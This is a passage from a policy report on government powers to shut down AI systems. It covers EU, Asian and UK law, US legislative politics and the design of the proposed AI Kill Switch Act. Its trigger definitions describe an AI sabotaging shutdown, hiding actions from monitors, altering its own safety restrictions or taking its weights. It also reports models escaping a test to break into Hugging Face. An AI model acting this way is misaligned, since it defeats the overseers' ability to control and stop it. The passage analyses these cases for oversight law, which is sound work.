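For frontier models, the important power is Article 93 of the EU AI Act, which lets the Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it under Article 101. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This is a better legal basis than anything in American law, because it covers the model itself and does not depend on the user's nationality. But it applies only to the European market, and a very rich developer might pay the fine rather than comply.

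Articles 79 to 83, Article 93 and the Article 101 fines have applied since 2 August 2026. The Act originally set the same date for most duties for high-risk systems, including the stop button requirement and the deployer's duty to suspend use, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying those duties by up to 16 months. A high-risk system on sale today may therefore have no stop function. Perez's survey, completed in October 2026, describes these powers but gives no example of their use.

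Europe's best-known AI shutdown happened under general privacy law. In spring 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and the company took ChatGPT offline in Italy for about four weeks.

### South Korea, Vietnam, China and the United Kingdom

South Korea has the provision that most resembles a kill switch. Under its Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, the head of any central government agency can tell a developer, provider or user to activate an "emergency shutdown" to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to, and the agency need not prove that anyone broke the law.

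Nobody has to build the shutdown function, because the Minister of Science and ICT can only recommend it. An agency could therefore give a valid order to a company that has no way to carry it out. Perez also doubts that a power spread across the central government, with no institution dedicated to using it, would work in an emergency. Korea's newer AI Framework Act, in force since January 2026, does not fix this. It lets the minister order a company to stop a violation, but only after an investigation, and it mentions emergency shutdown only in a provision that funds research into how to implement it.

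Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, in force since March 2026, specifies more fully who can stop an AI system. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. The competent state agency can also require a temporary suspension or recall when necessary, without waiting to see whether the company acts. The threshold is lower for systems that were already running when the law took effect. During a transition of 12 to 18 months, the state can suspend or terminate them if it decides that they risk causing serious harm, even if no incident has occurred.

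China's rules mostly apply to services and the content they produce. Under the 2023 measures on generative AI, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it. Regulators usually start with a warning, public criticism and a deadline for correction, and they can suspend the service if the provider refuses to make corrections or the circumstances are serious.

Measures on human-like chatbots, in force since July 2026, are closer to a safety stop. A provider that discovers a major security threat must limit or stop the service and keep the records. Regulators can order a provider to suspend its service if it refuses to correct violations, and app stores must refuse or remove offending apps. Fines go up to 200,000 yuan (less than $30,000), so suspension is the more serious penalty for a large company. None of these provisions requires a developer to be able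 to halt the underlying model.

As of July 2026, the United Kingdom, Australia, Canada, India and Singapore had no binding AI statute. British officials have to rely on general law and on companies' cooperation. English courts can act fast, even against unidentified people. In one case the High Court barred unknown defendants from distributing intimate images taken from a missing phone. Such an order stops people from publishing material, which is much narrower than halting an AI service. Britain's AI Security Institute can test models, but no AI statute lets it order them offline.

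### What the survey of forty instruments counts

Perez looked for provisions for stopping an AI system in forty AI governance instruments, including laws, international principles, technical standards and company policies. He found binding ones in seven: the EU AI Act, both Korean acts, Vietnam's law, two sets of Chinese measures and California's AI Transparency Act. Only the EU Act, Korea's informatization act and Vietnam's law target systems in operation. Under the EU Act, private companies carry out the direct stop, so Korea and Vietnam are the only places in the survey where an official can directly order a running system to halt.

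His rule counts a provision if it gives someone the power to order an interruption, or a duty to carry one out or make it possible. The interruption can affect a system's operation or the supply of a service. Enacted laws count even if they have not yet taken effect. The rule excludes suspensions of a single user, reporting duties and general enforcement remedies.

The figure of seven out of forty understates how common these powers are in AI law. Thirteen of the forty are state laws on companion chatbots that address much the same problem, and another twelve are international texts, technical standards and corporate commitments, most of which were never meant to be binding. Seven is nearly half of the remaining fifteen. But Perez uses a broad definition, which includes a California provision that cuts off one customer and leaves the system running for everyone else. It requires a provider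 to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has altered a system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-generated.

More importantly, Perez's survey excludes laws that regulate an activity which existed before AI, such as vehicle codes and employment-discrimination law, and laws that ban a particular output, such as deepfakes. His count therefore omits export controls, FTC deletion orders, injunctions, aircraft groundings and privacy law, although he discusses several of them elsewhere. The orders that took Fable offline worldwide and ChatGPT offline in Italy relied on laws outside the forty he counted.

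A government may have more power to stop an AI system than its AI statutes give it, but each older law applies only under its own condition, such as a foreign user, misused data or an unsafe aircraft. Article 93 of the EU AI Act is the only binding provision in the survey written for general-purpose models themselves, and the Commission has had that power for four months.

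## Whether legislatures can pass new limits on AI

If officials lack the legal power to stop an AI system, a legislature must be able to grant it. Several American states have passed binding laws on frontier AI since 2025. Congress has not, although its members introduced more than a dozen AI bills in 2026. At the end of 2025, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2025) listed one enacted federal AI law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with intimate images published without consent.

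Opponents of a bill need to stop it at only one stage between agenda-setting and enforcement, and AI bills have run into trouble at every stage.

| Stage | Bill or law | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda | Federal AI safety bills, September 2026 | The Speaker of the House said Congress could not rush them |
| Drafting | Great American AI Act | Its authors broke up the 269-page draft |
| Committee | FRONTIER Act | It went to committee in July, and one of its authors was rewriting it in November |
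| Vote | Utah's HB 286 | It cleared a House committee without dissent and died in the state Senate |
| Signature | California's SB 1047 | The governor vetoed it |
| Court challenge | Colorado's 2024 AI Act | The state replaced it before any court ruled |
| Enforcement | New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's audit rule | They start in 2027 and 2028 |

### State laws since SB 1047

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to keep the ability to shut them down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost and ignored how people used them. A year later the legislature passed SB 53, also written by state senator Scott Wiener, and Newsom signed it. SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, but not to keep a shutdown capability.

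Other states also chose to require reporting rather than a halt. Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* lists New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, an Illinois law that requires annual independent audits from 2028, and a narrower Connecticut law on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers.

Industry opposition does not always work. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, asked Connecticut's governor to veto the state's bill, but he signed it. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills of every kind introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, or roughly one in nine.

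In Utah, Republican state representative Doug Fiefia proposed a bill requiring large AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. In February 2026 a White House office wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The White House had no legal power over a state bill, but the letter helped to stop it. In June Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in a Republican primary with 69.5% of the vote. He plans to reintroduce the bill, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

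### Congress in 2026

The broadest federal attempt began on 4 June, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. It covered research funding, cybersecurity, teacher training and safety rules for the largest models. If introduced as a single bill, it would have gone to as many as eight House committees, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

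The authors therefore divided the package. Eleven bills containing most of it cleared the House Science Committee in July. The safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July and which went to the Energy and Commerce Committee. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that seven weeks from draft to bill is fast for Congress on any subject.

The eleven bills then stalled. None had reached the House floor by 17 September, and Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow". On 16 September, Representative Sam Liccardo and 106 other Democrats had asked Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel a recess and hold a vote on AI safeguards. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* reports that Johnson had already said on television that AI legislation couldn't be rushed. Obernolte hoped to combine the bills for a floor vote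 in December.

By 4 December, the argument had moved on to three bills about frontier models: a revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would let the government block dangerous models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) rates the SAFE AI Act the strongest. It is also the only one with support from both parties, though its only Republican supporter is Celeste Maloy of Utah. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version of the bill he helped to write.

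Democrats take over both chambers of Congress in January but have not settled who will handle AI. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next Speaker, has not ruled out a special House panel. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against such a panel to protect their own jurisdictions. Senate Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as leader over Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee on AI.

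Getting enough votes is a bigger obstacle. Most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and Democrats will have 56. If President Trump vetoed a bill, Congress would need two-thirds of each chamber to override him. If every member voted, an override would take at least 11 Republican senators and, on the current count of 259 House Democrats, 31 House Republicans. Trump's term and the new Congress both end in January 2029, so he will be able to veto bills throughout that Congress.

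Congress can act more quickly by attaching AI provisions to a bill it has to pass anyway. The annual defence bill for 2026 included rules on how the military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*. In November 2026 Johnson and Jeffries both supported including chip export limits in the next defence bill. But that push followed a spying scandal around Nvidia's chief executive, and both parties find it easier to support limits on chips for China than limits on American developers.

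### Who may override state law

Preemption means that a higher level of government overrides the laws of a lower one. Much of the fight over AI law in 2026 was about preemption, because a weak federal law that overrode stronger state laws could leave AI less regulated than before.

The technology industry's first big attempt to block state AI laws failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on them from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, directing the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also denies some federal broadband money to states whose AI laws the administration considers "onerous".

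The order does not repeal any state law, and a president has no power to do that. The administration needs a court or Congress to agree with it. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement that relied on another theory, that federal regulation would implicitly displace a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) indicates that by 29 November neither the task force nor the commission's theory had produced a court ruling.

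Congress could certainly preempt state laws. The June draft would have overridden state laws on how companies build AI models, but left states free to regulate how people use AI. The override would have lasted three years unless Congress renewed it. Trahan's office said federal rules would replace the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois.

That provision drew more opposition than any other. In a statement carried by ArcaMax, Brad Carson, a co-founder of the pro-regulation campaign group Public First, complained that it turned a floor on state legislation into a federal ceiling. The co-chairs of a House Democratic commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue", according to Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. In a letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states opposed the freeze.

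On 19 November Trahan published an outline that reversed the approach. The federal bill would override only weaker state laws and leave more protective ones in place. None of the three frontier bills now overrides stronger state laws.

CCIA's chief executive, Matt Schruers, still wants one national standard. At the panel Keith covered, he said conflicting rules cost small businesses most and might drive some services out of difficult states. This concern is reasonable for chatbot or age-verification laws but much weaker for frontier safety, since the FRONTIER Act and Fiefia's Utah bill cover only developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and few small businesses do that. Fiefia would let the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, but he objects to freezing state law for three years, which he called "a lifetime in AI".

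### Free speech and other constitutional limits

Companies can argue that a state AI law violates the Constitution. They rely most on the First Amendment, which protects them from being forced to speak as well as from censorship. A law that makes a developer publish facts about its model therefore regulates the developer's speech.

Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three tests that a court might apply:

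- Strict scrutiny is the default when a law dictates what someone must say. The state has to show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it rarely succeeds.
- Intermediate scrutiny, from a case called *Central Hudson*, applies to commercial speech. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary.
- The most lenient test, from *Zauderer*, allows a state to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" disclosures if they are reasonably related to a substantial interest and not too burdensome. Most disclosure laws survive it.

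The choice of test often decides the case, and courts have been moving away from the lenient one. In 2018 the Supreme Court struck down a California law on notices at pregnancy centres, partly because abortion is a controversial subject. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, later blocked two California laws under strict scrutiny. One required social media companies to report on how they moderate hate speech and misinformation, and the other required online services to report on risks to children. But in 2019 the same court had upheld a city's rule requiring shops to warn customers about radiation from mobile phones.

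In the leading AI case, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block California's AB 2013, which makes developers publish summaries of their training data. On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law, but he applied the intermediate test and warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing" later. Swift (2026) reports that xAI also argues the law exposes trade secrets comparable to the formula for Coca-Cola, while supporters compare the law to an ingredients label. The Ninth Circuit judges seemed sceptical of xAI at the appeal hearing on 18 November, according to *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026).

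A win for California would not make every transparency law safe. Sokhansanj and Arnold think that laws requiring developers to disclose facts are easier to defend than laws requiring them to make judgements. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require developers to describe how they assess and reduce risks. Those descriptions look more like the children's safety reports that the Ninth Circuit blocked than like a list of data sources.

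A shutdown order doesn't make a company say anything, so these disclosure cases don't directly threaten it. Two other xAI lawsuits come closer, because in them xAI argues that a model's output is protected speech. In Minnesota, the company challenged a ban on AI tools that generate realistic nude images of people. A judge refused to block the ban in September, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* records that the judge did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win its free speech claim, and that xAI has appealed.

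In the other case, xAI sued Colorado over its 2024 AI Act, which required developers and users of high-risk systems to guard against discrimination. Baker Botts' *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* (2026) lists xAI's four arguments: that the Act violates free speech, regulates business outside Colorado, leaves key terms too vague, and denies equal protection by exempting efforts to increase diversity. The Justice Department joined the suit.

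No court ruled on any of this. Colorado Politics' *Colorado’s unprecedented AI law can’t be enforced yet, judge rules* (2026) reports that both sides asked for a delay in enforcement and a judge granted it on 27 April. On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a narrower replacement. The original duties, which he had signed into law two years earlier, never took effect. xAI's lawsuit helped get rid of a law the company disliked without a win in court, but it was not the only reason for the change. Polis had expressed reservations when he signed the first version, according to National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026).

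### Campaign money and lobbying

Two networks of super PACs focused on AI regulation in the 2026 elections. Super PACs are campaign funds that can spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wants light federal rules, and its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Public First wants stricter rules and received $1 million from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Anthropic has also given millions of dollars to a nonprofit affiliated with Public First, on condition that the money is not spent on elections.

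| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Midterm spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

These figures come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. The win rates are weak evidence of influence, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found in late October that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

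Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act and ran for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, Public First spent $15 million for him, and he lost the June primary. Legislators in other states might well conclude that writing an AI law will draw heavy spending against them. But more AI money supported Bores than opposed him, so the spending can't fully explain his loss.

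The victory hurt Leading the Future too. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million. The network went on to spend more than $4.1 million on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, the sector's largest bet of the general election (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). It also spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, the governor-elect of Florida, who then came out in favour of state AI regulation.

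Lobbying is less visible to voters. From July to September, Nvidia reported spending $2.15 million on federal lobbying, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, each a company record. These total about $5.8 million. The watchdog Project On Government Oversight gives a total of $7.5 million, and Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) attributes the difference to accounting methods. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the same quarter.

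The network that favours stricter AI rules spent more on the elections than its opponents, although Infobae quotes Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety advocacy group, as saying that all the money is on the side of no regulation. But opponents can get more for their money, because they need only enough senators to block a bill, and even a friendly hearing can get a provision weakened. Some of Public First's money also comes from the AI industry, so a win for its candidates is not simply a defeat for the industry.

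### The call to slow down and the September accord

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay urging developers to increase AI capabilities more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk agreed with him. A researcher had earlier resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone within a decade, and OpenAI's agents had broken into another company, Hugging Face, that summer.

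Trump rejected the idea two days later. He asked when industry leaders had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy", and called the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax".

On 29 September Trump instead signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Altman, Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The executives committed their companies to internal controls, board oversight and outside audits. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it is voluntary. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) notes that the accord did not rule out later regulation.

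The White House has since gone a little further, with its SI Force giving frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. If that deadline rests only on the accord, a company that misses it would be breaking a promise without breaking the law.

The leaders' statements make it harder to claim that any limit would ruin the industry. They are weak evidence that the companies would accept a particular law, because a general call for restraint does not commit them to a specific limit or penalty. AP reports that it is still unclear how much oversight the companies would accept.

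### What voters did in November

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good.

The 56% figure is hard to interpret because the question combined two subjects. Someone angry about a data centre's effect on electricity bills counts the same as someone who fears losing control of AI. An AP poll in September asked about AI alone, and 64% of Americans said it was developing too fast.

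Voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, according to Crowell & Moring, while NDTV Profit counts 43 cities that voted for restrictions. These votes limit where companies can build, which may slow the growth of computing power, but they do not give anyone authority over a model that already runs somewhere else.

The elections also changed who writes the laws. Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who helped design Colorado's original act, won seats in the House. Democrats took full control of six more state governments and won the attorney general's office in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. Lau and colleagues expect states may act faster than Congress, and most state bills don't face a 60-vote threshold like the U.S. Senate's.

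### Delay in the European Union

The European Union has already passed the kind of law that Congress is debating, but it took years. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. During negotiations, lawmakers "scrambled to modify" it to cover generative models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. The Commission could not enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models until August 2026, more than five years after the proposal.

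Passing the law did not settle when companies would have to obey it. At the enforcement stage, a proposed delay to the duties for high-risk systems could push some of those duties back to December 2027. The Commission argued that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. Its powers over general-purpose models still took effect on time, so the delay affects the stop functions inside products more than the Commission's power over frontier developers.

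### Lost control or ordinary politics

Much of this is normal for legislatures. Most bills fail, committees protect their jurisdiction, and a 269-page bill covering eight committees' subjects would move slowly even if no company objected. A veto by an elected president is also a form of political control.

There is good evidence that politicians still respond to the public. In June the leading House draft would have frozen many state laws, but by December no major frontier bill would override a stronger state law. California passed a frontier law a year after its governor vetoed SB 1047. Companies also lost the Senate vote 99 to 1 and failed to stop Connecticut's law, which would be unlikely if they had already captured the process.

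But the laws that American states have passed for frontier developers mostly require them to publish information, file reports and submit to audits. SB 1047, the bill that would have required a shutdown capability, failed. No American legislature has yet given officials a general power to halt a frontier model. The successes therefore show that legislatures can pass limits on AI, but not whether they can pass the strongest ones, especially when developers oppose them.

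Ordinary politics may also be too slow, even if nobody has captured it. Van Hollen compared the Senate to a glacier facing a torrent of AI risks, according to Omni's *Förnyad vilja att enas om AI-reglering i USA*. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law, so if Congress passed it in the middle of 2027, they would start around the end of 2028. The Commerce Secretary's power to issue emergency halting orders would take effect almost immediately, which suggests one way to legislate at the usual pace without leaving officials powerless in the meantime.

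## How to write a shutdown power into law

A law that lets officials stop an AI system has to define which companies it covers, what they must be able to switch off, who may order it and on what evidence, and how a company gets its model back. Small differences in wording can decide whether the power works. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is a good text to test because it deals only with shutdown. Representatives Ted Lieu (D-California) and Nathaniel Moran (R-Texas) introduced it on 23 July 2026. In late November it was still in committee, and Lieu hoped to pass it before the new Congress met, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

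### Which companies and models the law covers

The Act would cover a company that meets three conditions:

- It operates an AI system whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices.
- It offers that technology to others through a hosted service, a programming interface or something similar.
- It earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

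The largest developers easily meet the revenue condition. Anthropic took in $17 billion from July to September, as Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (2026), so it earns $500 million in about three days. But a model released this year earned nothing last year, so if "such technology" in the bill means one particular system, Fable 5 would have been outside the Act when it came out in June. The bill's drafters presumably meant all of a company's large models together, and could remove the doubt by changing a few words.

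The second condition leaves out models that a developer uses only internally. It may also leave out a developer that publishes its weights for download and offers no hosted service. The Department of Homeland Security would have to update the definitions every year and consider how developers release their weights, so it could try to close the second gap by regulation.

Deciding which models are large enough is harder. The FRONTIER Act covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, while the Kill Switch Act sets its threshold in dollars. Comparing the two requires an estimate of what it would cost to rent the computing power for 10^26 operations.

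Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used for training, can perform about 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. Chips in a large training run spend some of their time waiting for data, so suppose they reach 40% of that speed:

10^26 ÷ (10^15 × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours.

The cost then depends on the hourly price of a chip. The prices below are assumptions.

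| Price per chip-hour | Cost of 10^26 operations | Operations that $100 million buys |
|---|---|---|
| $1.50 | $104 million | 9.6 × 10^25 |
| $2 | $139 million | 7.2 × 10^25 |
| $3 | $208 million | 4.8 × 10^25 |

On these figures the two thresholds are fairly close, and the dollar threshold covers somewhat smaller models. That order can reverse with 8-bit arithmetic, because the same chip is about twice as fast and 10^26 operations would cost only $69 million at $2 an hour.

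Both thresholds may be too high. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026) that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. The FRONTIER Act's definition would therefore miss most of the year's new models from a leading developer. The Kill Switch Act might cover a few more of them, but Kaplan gave only an upper limit on the operations used, so nobody outside Anthropic can say how many. It might also cover more if "developed" includes experiments and failed training runs as well as the final run.

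The bills also differ in how officials could correct the threshold. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) requires a Commerce Department official to set it at the level that best captures dangerous models, but only allows the official to raise it. If developers keep getting more capability out of less computing power, the official will need to lower it. Homeland Security could move the Kill Switch Act's threshold in either direction, and would probably have to, because $100 million buys more computing power as chips become cheaper to use.

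LawAI, a legal research group, recommends using computing power as a first filter alongside other tests, particularly evaluations of what a model can do. A shutdown law could cover every model above a cost threshold, plus any model below it that government testing finds dangerous. Developers would find it harder to predict which models the law covers, but that is better than a predictable threshold that misses frontier models.

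### What a company must be able to switch off

The Act would give Homeland Security 90 days from enactment to issue a rule on shutdown capability. Covered companies would have to be able to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the whole system down. The department would have to consider whether to require gentler measures too, such as slowing the system, disabling one ability, or moving its work to a backup or an earlier version. It would also publish voluntary technical standards for shutdowns, which would be due 90 days after the deadline for the rule.

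After an order, the company would have to preserve the weights and operating records, warn users where feasible, and confirm that it had complied. The department would then check, by inspection if necessary. This improves on the EU AI Act, which, Perez found, never requires anyone to confirm that a system has stopped.

TJ Marlin, who runs an AI security company and supports the idea of a kill switch law, says in Computer Weekly's *US government to consider AI Kill Switch law* that the switch "has to reach what the agent can do and touch". An agent that has broken into a network may have left software there that keeps running after inference stops. The bill's list of required abilities does not mention revoking an agent's passwords or cancelling instructions it has already sent.

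In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in May 2026 that would require data centres to install equipment for government-ordered shutdowns and rehearse using it, according to Okoone's *MPs propose establishing a legal “kill switch” for rogue AI systems*. This approach suits a country that hosts foreign companies' models, because the order goes to a data centre on its own soil. It is also cruder, because a shutdown could cut off hospital records running on machines next to the dangerous model. The bill was still before Parliament in July.

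### Who gives the order, and what triggers it

Under the Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security would give the shutdown order through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The Secretary would have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence but would not need their agreement. Other proposals give the decision to different people and set very different triggers.

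| Proposal | Who decides | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | A covered incident has already occurred |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Secretary of Commerce | An imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage |
| SAFE AI Act | Secretary of Commerce | A "serious and immediate danger", in the sponsors' description |
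| MONITOR Act | A regulator in the Commerce Department | A developer needs approval before it releases an advanced model |
| Anthropic's leaked draft | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks | A foreseeable, imminent risk on the same scale as in the FRONTIER Act |
| UK amendment | Secretary of State | A catastrophic risk to lives, essential services or national security |

The Kill Switch Act defines four kinds of covered incident. In the first, a shutdown instruction is sabotaged or interfered with. In the second, an AI system hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism. In the third, unintended conduct by the system kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. In the fourth, the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or obtaining its own weights.

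Three of the four triggers require no harm, so officials can act on a warning sign. The concealment trigger also has no minimum size. If a model hid one trivial file change from a monitor, the Secretary could technically act, and only the rule that the response must be proportionate would prevent a full shutdown.

But the Secretary can use this power only after an incident has happened. A test result or jailbreak that points to a future attack is not enough, so the Secretary could not have used it for the June order against Anthropic. Lieu nevertheless cited the cyber abilities of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as evidence that the law had fallen behind, according to Anadolu Agency.

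The FRONTIER Act has the opposite weakness, because it would let officials act before any harm occurs but only against a very large danger. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that three of the bill's four kinds of reportable safety incident don't require harm, so the government would learn of many events that it could not act on. If officials found that a model had resisted being switched off, they could stop it under the Kill Switch Act, but under the FRONTIER Act they could do so only if it also posed an imminent catastrophe. If they found a jailbreak that would soon help someone release a biological weapon, they could stop the model under the FRONTIER Act but not under the Kill Switch Act. A sound trigger would let officials act in both cases.

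Anthropic's draft, which Politico published in October, uses much the same numbers but a narrower list of causes. The danger must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Independent evaluators would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report an imminent risk. The Commerce Department would then have to persuade a federal judge, who would not defer to the department or the evaluators. Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) argues that this could make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today.

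He is probably right about speed. Judges can issue emergency orders within hours, but the department would first need its own detailed case, separate from the evaluators' findings. Anthropic has since said it will revise the draft's wording on state laws. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline for legislation that included government authority to block unsafe models, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. The outline also suggested that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build a more advanced one.

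The SAFE AI Act has no final text yet. The phrase in the table comes from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) and includes no numerical threshold. That gives officials more discretion, but a court would have to decide what "serious" means. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns about this problem, noting that Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022 and that four years later there was still no settled definition of an incident serious enough to report.

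Some proposals would require developers to show that a model is acceptable before releasing it. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, includes such a requirement, according to Targeted News Service's *Sen. Schiff Introduces Major AI Safety Package* (2026). An older Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would ban the deployment of any model above 10^26 operations unless its developer took part in federal testing, with fines of at least $1 million a day, as Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* explains. Representative Pramila Jayapal's charter framework goes further, requiring Congress to approve the right of AI companies worth $1 billion or more to operate and requiring federal approval of high-risk systems before release, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies*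 (2026).

Senators were also negotiating a draft in September that would have combined a duty of care for AI companies with a power to block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders propose to outlaw superintelligent AI.

If a model needs approval before release, officials can refuse it without proving an emergency, and nobody depends on it yet. Approval does not replace a shutdown power, because a model can pass its tests and turn out to be dangerous a year later.

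### Would the Act cover the Hugging Face incident?

Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped an internal test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The bill might well not apply to such a case, because a covered incident must take place "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" and this one began inside a test.

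The Secretary could argue that this was not red-teaming, or testing a system by attacking it, because the bill requires red-teaming to happen in a controlled environment and another company's live servers are not one. OpenAI could answer that "other structured testing" is a separate category with no such requirement. It could add that the test prompted the models to exploit security flaws, so they were pursuing roughly the goal they had been given. The bill also doesn't cover one of the two models, which was unreleased, unless OpenAI had made it available to a third party.

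Anadolu Agency concluded that the incident would not necessarily have triggered the law. That seems right, and it is odd for a bill that the incident helped to prompt. An exclusion for tests makes sense, because developers would otherwise have a reason not to look for dangerous behaviour. Congress could keep the exclusion but end it once a system affects any machine or person outside the test. The FRONTIER Act is better in one respect, because its emergency orders also cover models that a company is still developing or uses only internally.

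### Appeals, expiry and restart

To illustrate the Act's timetable for appeals, suppose the Secretary had issued an order under the Act at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, when the Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic.

| Deadline | What has to happen |
|---|---|
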